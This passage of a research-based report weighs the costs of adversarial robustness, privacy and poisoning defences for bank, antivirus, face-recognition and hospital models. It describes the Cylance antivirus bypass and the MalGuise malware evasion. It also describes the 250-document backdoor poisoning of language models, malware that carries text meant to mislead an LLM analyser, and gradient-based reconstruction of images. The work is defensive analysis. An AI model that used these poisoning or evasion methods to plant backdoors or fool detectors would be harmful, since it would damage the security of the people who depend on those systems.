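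Differential privacy is a recommended defence against inversion, and grouping rare cases together could reduce the noise it requires. For example, a bank could list its only oyster farmer under "other occupations" and need less noise to hide her, but its predictions for oyster farmers would probably get worse.

All of these measures have drawbacks, mostly the staff time they take or the inconvenience to honest customers. Raff and colleagues prefer them because their effects are easier to predict.

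### The Cylance bypass

Most of these substitutes fail when the attacker has a copy of the model. Cylance sold an antivirus program that used a neural network to judge whether a file was malicious. In July 2019 the security firm Skylight Cyber reported that it had reverse-engineered the product and found strings of text that made the network treat a file as harmless. An attacker could add these strings to the end of a malicious file without changing how the malware ran.

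*Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an alert from the CERT Coordination Center, a US organisation that publishes software flaws, reports that the bypass worked on about 85% of the malicious files tested. Cylance measured 50% in its own tests. Either rate would let an unskilled attacker succeed after a few tries, so the difference hardly matters.

Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July and sent out a fix three days later. It added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. It described the flaw as fully fixed. The CERT Coordination Center expected the fix to stop the known strings and make new ones harder to find, but thought the remaining features almost certainly left enough room for an attack. Skylight Cyber wrote in a 7 September update to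 *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) that the attack still worked on the home edition, and revealed that the strings came from the video game *Rocket League*.

Cylance could not have protected its product by limiting queries or watching for suspicious customers, because anyone could buy the software and test files against it in private. Raff and colleagues accept that robust machine learning was one of the few workable answers. Their table lists white-box attacks as impractical, but selling the software gave every customer something close to white-box access. The bank also faces criminals, but it keeps its loan model on its own servers, so it can rely on substitutes for robustness, such as query limits, that an antivirus company doesn't have.

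Cylance's customers needed defenses beyond a robust model. The CERT Coordination Center advised them to inspect files with other tools too, such as email filters and network monitors, and advised security companies to keep using signatures and hand-written rules alongside machine learning.

### What robust malware detectors cost now

Research since 2025 allows a better estimate of z for malware, but it also shows that a single number for accuracy is misleading, because a detector can either miss malware or block harmless programs. Since most programs are harmless, even a low rate of false alarms produces a lot of them. Suppose a company's computers encounter 100,000 new programs in a month, of which 100 are malicious. If the detector wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless programs, it raises 999 false alarms, about ten times the number of malicious programs. If hardening the model raises the false-alarm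 rate to 2%, staff have to deal with another 999 false alarms.

Researchers tend to fix the false-alarm rate first and then compare how much malware each model catches. In *EXE-Bench*, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) did this for 30 Windows malware detectors, setting the rate at 1% wherever the design allowed it. They trained all the models on the same data and measured initial detection, detection on files collected five years later, resistance to modified malware, and speed. Models that used features chosen by human experts, such as which system functions a program calls, did better on almost every measure. Most of the deep networks that learned directly from a file's raw bytes were accurate at first but coped badly with newer files or small changes. For malware, the choice of model may therefore provide some robustness without adversarial training.

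Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, measured the downside of adversarial training more directly. They tested a detector that periodically adapts to new malware at three false-alarm rates. One of their attacks, MalGuise, changes the malicious program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code that does nothing useful. It then checks the detector's score and keeps the changes that lower it. MalGuise succeeded 13% of the time against the undefended detector.

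When Li and colleagues trained the detector on recent malware that MalGuise had modified, the attack's success rate fell to 5.1%, and the detector still caught about as much ordinary malware. Modifying the older training data as well lowered the rate to 3.2%, but this version lost 32–44% of its ability to detect malware and took 76.8 times as long to train. The first defence is probably worth having for almost any company with this kind of detector. The second stops about two more attacks in every hundred, so it would make sense only if modified malware were many times as common as ordinary malware.

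Neither defence helped against a white-box attack that changed the numbers the detector calculates from a file. Training against that attack did not protect against MalGuise either. This is the weakest point in Raff and colleagues' equation, in which the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles honest inputs. A more general version replaces A − z with the difference between f, the share of attacks that beat the ordinary model, and g, the share that beat the robust one:

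c_a / c_n = (1 − p)z / (p(f − g))

The bank's version A classifies 92% of honest applications and 30% of manipulated ones correctly. Version B gets 88% and 65% right, so f is 0.70 and g is 0.35. If one application in a hundred is manipulated, the bank should choose B only if an error on a manipulated application costs at least 11.3 times as much as an error on an honest one. The original formula gives a threshold of 4.5. It therefore favors robust models too much, and correcting it strengthens Raff and colleagues' case against them.

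Other results are more favourable to adversarial training. In *REPLICANT* (2026), it lowered detection at first but mildly improved most detectors as malware changed. The initial loss of accuracy may therefore overstate z for a detector used for years. The training worked better when it included a wide variety of attacks. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) reports that adding correctly labelled adversarial samples to the training data reduced successful evasion.

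Builders can also choose features that attackers can't change freely. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes detectors whose score can only rise as certain features increase. A detector of this kind that counts only signs of malice would have stopped the Cylance attack, because adding text to a file could never make it look safer. The experiments still showed a trade-off between robustness and detection. Many signs that a file is harmless help a detector recognize honest files, but this kind of detector has to ignore any that an attacker could fake.

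Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that a certificate of robustness shows that small changes to an input won't change the model's answer, but not that the answer is right. If an attacker has already modified a file enough for the detector to call it harmless, the detector may certify that wrong answer. *Position* also warns that certificates can help attackers by showing them where to search, so companies should not reveal certificates to untrusted users.

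Reducing computation can also weaken robustness. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) describes a detector that runs a lightweight check first and sends only some files on for more intensive analysis. This saved a lot of computing with only a slight loss of detection, but it gave attackers more to target, since a file that gets past the first check may never receive the fuller analysis.

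### Attackers change their minds

The cost model treats p, the share of inputs that are attacks, as fixed, but fraudsters and malware writers choose their methods according to what works. Suppose a bank measures p at one in a thousand and keeps its ordinary model, because a robust one would be worthwhile only if an error on an attack cost 55 times as much as an ordinary error. Then someone posts instructions for beating the bank's application form, and attacks rise to one application in twenty. With the same accuracy figures, the robust model would now be worthwhile if an error on an attack cost only about 1.06 times as much. The bank's original estimate of p was correct when it was made, but it was a poor basis for choosing a model meant to last for years.

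Raff and colleagues partly concede this. They write that if a company improves only its standard security, attacks on its model will eventually become the easiest way in, so robustness belongs in its long-term plans. They say robustness should already concern governments and their suppliers, companies whose models go into other companies' software, and high-reward targets such as banks. Their advice against robust models therefore applies least to the two businesses considered here, although they would still have a bank start with a risk assessment and harden only its riskiest models.

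In 2025 Check Point Research found a malicious program that contained text meant to mislead a language model analysing it. The text failed to mislead the two OpenAI models the researchers tested, and they could only guess at the author's motive, which may have been curiosity. One failed attempt is little evidence of how common such attacks are. But hidden text takes almost no effort to add, so they could quickly become more common if someone found wording that worked.

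### Poisoning with 250 documents

Raff and colleagues set the probability of poisoning at about zero, arguing in part that an attacker who has to alter a lot of data could better spend the effort elsewhere. But in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker may not need to alter much. Their team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

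Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, with the aim of creating a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared. A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked for every size of model. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that attackers needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models harder to poison.

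The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, or trained them further on a smaller set of examples. The backdoor in these experiments made a model answer harmful requests that it would otherwise have refused. In another experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had inserted it.

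This result does not show that anyone can corrupt any model with 250 web pages. Anthropic writes that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code. It also thinks attackers' main difficulty is getting their documents into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could make that page longer.

Souly and colleagues did not test fraud models either, so the figure of 250 may not apply to the bank. But the fraud ring described earlier, which repays small loans to make a fictitious employer look reliable, could produce that many records. At $500 per loan, the ring would need at most $125,000 and would lose little more than the interest. Its records would make up about 0.6% of the bank's 40,000 files. Signing the data would not stop this, because the records are genuine and their labels are correct. A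 person who reviewed new data before each retraining might notice 250 customers with the same unknown employer.

The "unrealistic" rating is therefore reasonable for a model that a company trains occasionally on its own checked records, but too optimistic for models that keep learning from data strangers supply, such as Gmail's spam filter. Antivirus companies also have to train on files that criminals wrote.

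### What European law requires of credit models

A lender in the European Union will have to consider these attacks. The EU's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that judge the creditworthiness of individuals. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), a notice from the European leasing industry's trade body, points out an exception for systems that detect financial fraud. The lender's loan model would be covered, but a separate model that looked for forged payslips would not, at least under the creditworthiness category.

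Article 15 (official text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page) requires a high-risk system to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Robustness here mostly means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup, while deliberate attacks come under cybersecurity. The provider's technical measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. "Where appropriate", they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, inputs designed to make the model fail, and attacks on confidentiality.

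The article does not mention adversarial training or set a minimum score. A bank could plausibly meet it with limits on applications, audits and document checks, if it could show that these suited its risks. To show this, it would need something like Raff and colleagues' calculation, including an estimate of p that it could defend to a regulator. Providers must also state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. This might slightly discourage robustness, since the bank would have to report 88% accuracy on honest applications for version B, while a competitor could advertise 92%.

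*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between the legal terms and how machine learning researchers use them. Nolte and colleagues hope technical standards will close this gap. Delays to those standards are one reason the rules do not apply yet.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and the other uses on the same list. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a summary for businesses, advises companies not to count on another delay, because the new date does not depend on whether the standards are ready. A credit model already in use before the new date falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that installs a model in November 2027 and leaves its design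 unchanged could therefore avoid Article 15 for years, but attackers would also have plenty of time to study the model.

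## Face recognition

In April 2020 a security researcher found that anyone on the internet could log in to a code repository belonging to Clearview AI, an American company that identifies people by searching a huge collection of photographs copied from the web. The repository had a password, but a misconfigured server let any visitor register as a new user. According to Biometric Update's *Server misconfiguration leaks source code for Clearview AI biometrics apps*, which draws on a report by TechCrunch, a visitor could then reach source code, secret keys and credentials for the company's cloud storage, which held finished and unreleased versions of its apps. Engadget's *Server screw-up exposes Clearview’s facial recognition AI software* adds that the leak included tokens that gave access to the company's internal Slack messages without a password. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said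 the leak exposed no "personally identifiable information, search history or biometric identifiers", according to IAPP's *Misconfigured server exposes Clearview AI’s internal data*.

The mistake was an ordinary security failure, but at a face-recognition company such a failure can also undo privacy and adversarial robustness. An outsider who finds the keys to the company's model storage can copy the model and so become a white-box attacker instead of a black-box one. He can then test disguises on his own computer, where the company can't count his attempts, and try to recover the faces of people in the training data. The reported leak consisted of code, keys and apps, not a trained model, and code alone isn't enough for these attacks. But cloud credentials may well give access to a model, and any app that recognises faces on the phone itself has to contain one.

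Operators of face recognition systems have strong reasons to want both privacy and robustness. The training data are pictures of identifiable people, who can't change their faces after a leak as they would a password, and impostors, such as those who tried to fool ID.me, stand to gain money. But researchers have found that some privacy defences weaken robustness, and vice versa.

### Robust training can reveal the training photographs

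Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) tested the first direction in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. One of their datasets was Yale Face, which has 2,414 grey-scale photographs of 38 people under different lighting. They trained on 1,900 photographs and held back 514.

They compared an ordinary model with models trained by six robust methods. Three were versions of adversarial training, and the other three were verifiable methods, which calculate a limit on how wrong the model could be under any permitted change and train the model to lower that limit. All six defended against changes to each pixel of up to 8/255 (about 3%) of the brightness range.

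Song and colleagues then used membership inference to tell training photographs from held-back ones. Since each photograph had an even chance of coming from either group, a coin toss would be right half the time. They therefore measured the attacker's advantage:

advantage = 2 × (accuracy − 0.5)

This measure is zero for an attacker who guesses at random and 100% for one who is always right. It equals the share of training photographs the attacker correctly flags minus the share of other photographs he wrongly flags.

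| Training method | Correct on new photographs | Correct on manipulated new photographs | Advantage using the plain photograph | Advantage of the best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Adversarial, standard | 96.7% | 77.6% | 23.4% | 37.7% |
| Adversarial, distance penalty | 93.8% | 55.1% | 24.5% | 28.1% |
| Adversarial, consistent outputs | 93.8% | 83.9% | 16.1% | 31.2% |
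| Verifiable, duality | 92.8% | 83.7% | 11.8% | 29.0% |
| Verifiable, abstract interpretation | 83.3% | 50.4% | 30.2% | 34.1% |
| Verifiable, interval bounds | 85.8% | 69.7% | 20.9% | 52.1% |

All six methods increased the best attacker's advantage, by up to 4.5 times. Given 200 photographs, half of them from the training set, the attacker would correctly judge whether a photograph was in the training set about 112 times with the ordinary model and 152 times with the interval-bounds model.

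The leak arises because a builder can enforce robustness only around the training examples. The finished model is therefore more stable under small changes to training photographs than to new ones. The standard version got 99% of manipulated training photographs right and 78% of manipulated new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap by altering a photograph in the most damaging direction and checking the model's confidence. If the confidence stays high, the photograph was probably in the training set.

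Other experiments support this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, Song and colleagues removed 60 training images in batches of ten, retraining after each batch. The removals changed confidence in the missing images more for the robust model than for the ordinary one. Leakage also increased with the strength of protection. The best attack was right 66.5% of the time against a model that resisted changes of 2/255, and 75.7% of the time against one that resisted 8/255.

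Robust training doesn't always raise the risk. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the three verifiable methods gave the attacker less advantage than ordinary training did, because the models fitted even their training pictures poorly. On Yale Face, the most robust models didn't leak the most. The consistent-outputs method resisted more manipulation than interval bounds, was eight points more accurate on ordinary photographs, and gave the attacker a much smaller advantage. An operator who needs robustness should therefore compare methods on leakage too, since a robust method that leaks less may be available.

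In the Yale Face attack, the attacker learns which photographs the builder trained on but not who was in the dataset, because all 38 people appear in both the training and the held-back photographs. This could help someone who wants evidence that a company trained on her picture without permission.

A larger dataset may remove most of the danger. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) found that membership inference failed against a well-trained model that answered a yes-or-no question about CelebA, a collection of about 202,000 celebrity pictures. The attack worked only when they deliberately overfitted a model, so that it was 94% accurate on its training data and 77% on new pictures, and even then the attack was right only about 61% of the time. Song and colleagues' result is thus more worrying for an employer that trains on a few photographs of each member of staff than for a company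 with millions of pictures.

### Private models can rely on details that people can't see

The second direction concerns model inversion, in which the attacker tries to recover a recognisable face from the model. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) studied models that name the person in a photograph. Their attacker has white-box access to the model and an image generator that produces realistic faces. The attacker picks a person the model knows and adjusts the generator's settings until the model is confident that the generated face belongs to that person. Leakage is the share of reconstructions for which a separate classifier's first guess is the intended person.

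Many defences rest on the idea that a model leaks faces because it retains too much information about its training pictures. Torp and colleagues present three experiments against this idea, using FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity photographs:

- They changed one defence so that it sharply lowered a standard measure of the dependence between the pictures and the model's internal values. Leakage rose from 78.0% to 81.5%.
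- They shuffled the names on the training pictures, which forced a model to memorise each one. The model got 99.6% of its training pictures right, but the attack recovered nothing useful.
- They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training picture before training. The attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for an undefended model of about the same accuracy that had seen whole pictures.

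The last result is possible because the attacker doesn't need the original photograph. The generator has already learned what faces look like, so it can probably fill in a plausible face around the few details that the model supplies.

Torp and colleagues' own explanation builds on a 2019 paper by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues about non-robust features. These patterns help a model classify new pictures correctly, but people can't see them and tiny changes can destroy them. For example, a model might recognise a woman by the shape of her nose or by a faint texture common in pictures of her. If it relies on the texture, an attacker who works backwards from the model gets something that doesn't look like her, but someone who wants to fool the model needs to change only the texture.

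This explanation implies that privacy defences work by pushing models towards non-robust features, so Torp and colleagues measured leakage and robustness together. They used 18 models, some undefended and the rest protected by one of three privacy defences, and fitted a formula:

leakage = b₀ + b₁ × (ordinary accuracy) + b₂ × R(0.0025) + b₃ × R(0.0005) + b₄ × R(0.00001)

R(s) is the model's accuracy when an attacker may change every pixel by up to a fraction s of the brightness range. The formula fit the data very closely, with an R-squared of 0.93 for the plain linear version and 0.95 for a variant designed for percentages (1 is a perfect fit). Ordinary accuracy added almost nothing to the fit once the formula included robustness.

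In the same fit, each percentage-point cut in leakage went with a loss of 0.31 points of robust accuracy against changes of 0.0025, 5.4 points against changes of 0.0005, and 0.91 points against changes of 0.00001. The 5.4-point figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 58.3. One defence, which trains only part of the network on the private photographs, cut leakage from 88.2% to 19.0% on FaceScrub, but its accuracy against changes of 0.0005 fell from 89.9% to zero.

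Whether these losses matter in practice is less clear. Torp and colleagues chose such small changes because every model, defended or not, scored 0% at the usual 8/255. An ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so even the largest of the three changes is too small to save in a picture at the model's resolution. The formula is good evidence about which features the models use, but an operator whose model already fails against changes of 8/255 loses little practical protection by adding one of these defences.

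### Anti-adversarial training

A correlation across 18 models doesn't prove that non-robust features cause the privacy gain. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method that encourages such features directly, which they call anti-adversarial training:

min over θ of E[ L(f(x; θ), y) + λ × min over δ ∈ Δ of L(f(x + δ; θ), y′) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on a picture x of person y. For the second, the computer picks another person y′ at random and looks for a small change δ that makes the model mistake the picture for y′. The model then learns to answer y′ for the changed picture, so it relies on the invisible change and treats the visible face as noise. Adversarial training would instead teach it to keep answering y. The number λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term is still needed because a model can't recognise faces accurately enough from non-robust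 features alone.

Torp and colleagues trained ten models on FaceScrub, randomly assigning half of them to the new method. The method cut the share of successful reconstructions from 84% to 6.5%. This result is much stronger evidence than the fitted formula because the assignment was random and the added term was the only planned difference between the two groups.

Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's survey, *SoK: Unintended Interactions among Machine Learning Defenses and Risks*, had attributed such side effects to a different cause, overfitting and memorisation. Each account can be right about a different kind of leak. Membership inference works when a model treats particular photographs differently from others, as it does when it has memorised them. Inversion recovers a person's general appearance, which a model can learn without memorising any single picture. The model trained on shuffled names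 resisted inversion, but membership inference would probably work very well on it, because it had learned little except the pictures themselves. A defence that works against one of these attacks may therefore fail against the other.

### Stronger attacks and a different judge

The formula covered only three kinds of defence, and Torp and colleagues found that it did not apply to defences that disrupt the attack itself. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, the same team (Smith, Torp and Breuer, 2026) later applied the formula to more defences, and to models trained with common methods such as adversarial training. The R-squared fell from 0.95 to 0.32, and some defences appeared to provide privacy without the expected loss of robustness.

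Smith and colleagues suspected that the attack had failed on those models, not that the models were private. The attack uses gradients to find small adjustments to the generated face that raise the model's confidence, and some defences flatten or distort those gradients. So they changed the function that the attack optimises and made its initial steps ten times larger. On FaceScrub, the measured leakage rose by between 1.16 and 6.59 times for all but one of the models in their main test. They also replaced the classifier that judges the reconstructions with an adversarially trained one, which relies more on visible features.

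| Model (FaceScrub) | Standard attack | Strongest of the attacks | Standard attack, robust judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 82.3% | 96.9% | 46.3% |
| Only part trained on private pictures | 15.1% | 45.9% | 13.1% |
| Suppressed slopes | 10.5% | 69.2% | 6.9% |
| Trapdoors that mislead the attack | 40.1% | 87.3% | 23.2% |
| Adversarial training, weaker | 67.6% | 84.2% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial training, stronger | 43.0% | 63.2% | 90.1% |
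| Anti-adversarial training | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

The slope-suppressing defence had looked nearly as good as anti-adversarial training, but it mostly just made the standard attack fail. Evasion researchers have had the same problem with defences tested only on weak attacks. Operators should therefore discount privacy claims based on one attack with fixed settings.

The choice of judge matters even more for adversarial training. On the same reconstructed images, the stronger version leaks roughly half as much as the undefended model according to the standard judge, but nearly twice as much according to the robust one. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth. A third measure, the distance between reconstructed and real faces in another recognition system, is also inconclusive. Under the standard attack, it puts the weaker version's reconstructions closer to the real faces than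 the undefended model's, and the stronger version's farther away. Privacy depends on whether a person would recognise the face, and the robust judge may capture this better because it relies more on what people can see. If so, adversarial training exposes faces, as Felipe Mejia and colleagues had reported in 2019.

With both changes, a formula refitted to only the original kinds of model predicted leakage in the others with an R-squared of 0.74. Its predictions were typically off by about 16 percentage points, so it can give a rough warning but cannot certify a particular model. Smith and colleagues left anti-adversarial training out of this fit because it deliberately lowers robustness, which the formula uses as a predictor. They describe this training as a tool for showing the tradeoff, not a practical defence. It remains an open question whether any practical defence can prevent reconstruction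 without losing robustness.

### What privacy noise does to robustness

None of the defences in those experiments gives a mathematical guarantee like that of differential privacy. But earlier experiments had found that differentially private training tends to make models easier to fool, and *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) offers a theory of why. Private training adds random noise to every update of the model's parameters. Some of the noise stays in the model as patterns unrelated to the right answer, and the parameters tend to grow as the noise accumulates. Large parameters magnify small changes in the input. If noise pushes a parameter from 2 to 10, changing a pixel by 0.01 moves the result by 0.1 instead of 0.02.

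Xu and Chen prove an upper limit on the model's loss under attack. One part of the limit is proportional to the amount of noise and grows with the square root of the number of training steps. The actual loss may be lower than the limit, and the proof covers only small networks and simplified data. In simulations, noise made the model easier to fool for some groups of examples but not for all.

Their tests on real images of handwritten digits suggest when private training harms robustness most. They trained private models with a privacy budget of 3, then repeated the test with the digits shrunk inside a growing blank border. Without a border, the model got 97% of digits right, and 95% under attack. With the widest border, it got 86% right, but only 1% under attack. So private training doesn't always ruin robustness, and a strong, clear signal helps. If the result holds for faces, it favours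 systems that crop each picture tightly around the face. The theory also predicts larger errors for small groups, which would hurt people who appear rarely in the training data.

The noise can also weaken poisoning attacks. Waheed and colleagues tested this on a language model that classified film reviews, planting a trigger word in some of the 67,349 training records to create a backdoor. With 67 poisoned records, the backdoor worked 98.9% of the time after ordinary training but only 2.0% after private training with a privacy budget of 1. With 673 poisoned records, it worked about half the time after private training, and with 3,367 it worked 98.6% of the time. The private models were between five and eight percentage points less accurate on clean reviews.

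The protection fades because the guarantee covers individuals, not crowds. In theory, an attacker who faces a privacy budget of ε has to alter at least ln(τ)/ε records to reduce the cost of his attack by a factor of τ. For a tenfold reduction at a budget of 1, that is only three records. The defence did far better than this minimum against 67 records, but an operator can't count on that. For face recognition, private training might defeat someone who slips in a few dozen doctored portraits, but probably not someone who supplies thousands. (In federated learning, where many devices train one model together, the same noise can also make poisoned updates harder to spot.)

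### Which defences work together

An operator who wants several protections needs to know which ones conflict. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a rule, Def\Con, that predicts conflicts without training any models. The rule starts from the order in which the operator applies two defences.

If two defences act at the same stage, such as during training, the rule predicts a conflict when the later one changes the whole model, because it may overwrite what the earlier one did. If they act at different stages, they conflict only when the earlier defence relies on a weakness that the later one removes. For example, someone might add hidden marks to her photographs so she can later prove that a company trained on them. The marks work as a deliberate backdoor, and adversarial training suppresses backdoors.

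| Defences, in order | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden marks in the training data, then adversarial training | conflict | training suppresses the marks |
| Hidden marks that prove ownership of the model, then private training | conflict | noise suppresses the marks |
| Adversarial training, then fingerprinting (identifying a stolen copy by its behaviour) | compatible | fingerprinting changes nothing in the model |
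| Private training, then explanations of the model's answers | compatible | explanations leave the model as it is |
| Adversarial and private training together | predicted conflict | both reshape the whole model |

The rule was right about seven of eight pairs of defences that other researchers had tested. The exception involved a subtler hidden mark, which survived private training because the marked pictures did not stand out from the rest. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs on clothing pictures and on UTKFace, a set of face pictures that the models sorted by whether the person was under 30. The rule's balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to compatible and conflicting pairs, was 86%, compared with 36% for a simpler rule that defences at different stages are always compatible.

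They did not test the last pair in the table, adversarial training with private training, because combining the two requires changes to the standard methods. That pair matters most here. Their survey of earlier work suggests that the combination is difficult but possible. Jamie Hayes and colleagues found that models trained with both did worse on new data, while other teams redesigned the training so that the privacy guarantee still held. On UTKFace, each defence alone reduced accuracy, from 80.3% with no defence to 73.4% with adversarial training and 74.1% with private training at a privacy budget of 2.89. Even after adversarial training, the model got only 37.4% of manipulated faces right.

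Duddu and colleagues call defences compatible if each still works for its intended purpose when they are combined, and they measure private training by its privacy budget. An operator could therefore combine adversarial training with fingerprinting, get a prediction that the two are compatible, and still have the membership leak that Song and colleagues found, because neither defence is designed to prevent it.

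Waheed and colleagues' library measures such side effects, some of which are small or unclear. They tested whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer people's race or sex from a model's outputs. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of news photographs, the attacker's accuracy was 67–72% for race, with no steady trend, and about 75–77% for sex. The training had not made those models very robust, so the result doesn't settle whether it helps such attackers.

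In one study, adversarial training made face recognition models easier to steal by querying them. The copies agreed with the original on 88% of faces when the training was weak and on nearly all of them when it was strong. They matched partly because the originals had become less accurate and more predictable. Still, a defence against evasion that makes a model easier to copy could help a black-box attacker get something close to white-box access.

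### Who has the full model

In the inversion experiments, and in the membership-inference experiments with the largest figures, the attacker has the complete model. This is realistic for some face-recognition systems but not for others.

A company that runs its model on its own servers and returns only a name and a score faces mostly black-box attackers. As a rough estimate from the Yale Face results, an attacker who submits plain photographs and reads the confidence scores gets an advantage of at most 30%, about 2.6 times the advantage against the ordinary model. The 52% figure requires access to the model's internal details. The company can reduce the leak further by withholding exact scores, although, as with the bank, membership inference can work from the name alone.

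Inversion is less of a concern for such a company unless someone first steals the model, so stolen credentials like Clearview's are the more urgent problem. Suppose a firm uses face recognition at its office doors for 5,000 employee entries a day. The defence that trains only part of the network lowered accuracy on FaceScrub from 95.8% to 91.1%. With the same drop, the firm would make about 235 more mistakes a day to protect against an attack that requires a break-in first. Better control of keys and servers would make that break-in less likely without lowering accuracy, and would protect the stored photographs too. Anti-adversarial training lowers accuracy less (from 94.3% to 94.1% on FaceScrub in Smith and colleagues' test), but door cameras add blur and compression that could wipe out the very faint features it relies on, so the firm would need to test it on its own cameras.

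The risk from inversion also depends on the system's design. The models in the inversion experiments have one output for each person in the training data, and the attack tries to raise a chosen person's output. Many commercial systems instead turn a face into a list of numbers and compare it with lists stored for enrolled people. Developers often remove the outputs for the training identities before release, so the attack has no named person's output to target. The stored lists then become the sensitive data, and protecting them is mainly a matter of general security.

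Evasion in these experiments also differs from most fraud. The attackers change pixels by invisible amounts, whereas the people who tried to cheat ID.me used masks, wigs and pictures of others. Adversarial training against pixel changes of 8/255 does little to stop disguises such as wigs. Checking that a live person is in front of the camera and having humans review doubtful cases address that threat without making the model leak more information. Pixel attacks are more plausible where users upload image files, because they control every pixel, and where the service doesn't limit attempts, because they can keep searching for a change that works.

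Makers of locks, doorbells and cameras that recognise faces on the device have fewer options because, like Cylance, they give every customer something close to white-box access. If they use adversarial training to stop evasion, they should test the model for reconstruction with adapted attacks and more than one judge. Training on people who have consented, and removing the outputs for those people before shipping, would leave much less to reconstruct.

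## Hospital models

Patients can lose a job or a relationship over a leaked diagnosis, and they cannot change their medical history afterwards. Hospitals therefore have a stronger reason than most operators of machine learning models to put privacy first. But the noise added to protect training data also makes a model miss more disease, so defending against an implausible attacker may harm the patients the hospital means to protect. A hospital has to decide which attackers to expect before it decides how much protection to use.

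### What the law requires

In the United States, the Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) requires hospitals, insurers and many of their contractors to assess the risks to electronic health records and take reasonable and appropriate measures to reduce them. These organizations may weigh the cost of a measure against how likely and how serious the risk is. HIPAA no longer restricts the records once a hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names and exact dates, or an expert has judged the risk of identifying anyone to be very small.

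The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent, medical care or certain research (Article 9). Article 32 requires security measures appropriate to the risk, given current technology and cost, and lists encryption as one example. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to create a high risk, including large-scale use of health data.

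Neither law mentions differential privacy or sets a privacy budget (ε). A hospital could train a model at ε = 1 or ε = 8 and defend either choice if its assessment described a believable attacker. Removing identifiers is a weak defence for images. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, point out that someone can recover the contours of a patient's face from a brain scan with the name removed and match them to public photographs.

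### The attacker behind epsilon

Differential privacy protects a patient even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, has the patient's scan, can interfere with training and has unlimited computing power. This attacker only has to find out whether the scan was in the training set. Ziller and colleagues doubt that hospitals face such an attacker, since someone who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack a model to get it. They think patients care more about whether an outsider could reconstruct a scan.

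They therefore compared the worst-case attacker just described with two others. The relaxed attacker doesn't have the target image, but has a tool that either reconstructs it perfectly or fails, and must decide which has happened. The realistic attacker knows the size of the images but nothing about their contents, and can still redesign the model.

The realistic attack targets hospitals that train a model together without pooling their scans. A central server sends out the model, and each hospital returns gradients, the numbers that tell the server how to adjust it. A dishonest server can put an extra layer at the front of the model that computes weighted sums of the pixels, such as

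s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and can tell the hospital to train on one image at a time. If the gradient for b is g, then the gradient for w₁ is g × x₁. The server divides the second by the first to get the brightness of pixel x₁, and does the same for every other pixel.

Private training disrupts this by capping the combined size of each image's gradients and adding random noise to each one. If an image has 50,000 pixels and the cap is 1, a typical gradient is about 0.0045, because the pixels share the cap. In one of the experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.054, about 12 times as large, so dividing one noisy gradient by another gives nonsense. But an attacker who already has the image knows what all 50,000 gradients should look like and can combine them into one test, in which the signal is about 18 times as large as the noise. This small amount of noise therefore prevents an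 attacker from seeing the scan but does little to prevent one from confirming that the hospital used it.

### Accuracy and risk at each budget

Ziller and colleagues trained models on three collections of medical images:

- RadImageNet has more than 1.3 million CT, MRI and ultrasound images, which the model sorts into 165 categories.
- HAM10000 has 10,015 photographs of skin lesions. The model decides whether a lesion needs immediate treatment, as 1,954 of them do.
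- MSD Liver has only 131 CT scans, on which the model outlines the liver and any tumours.

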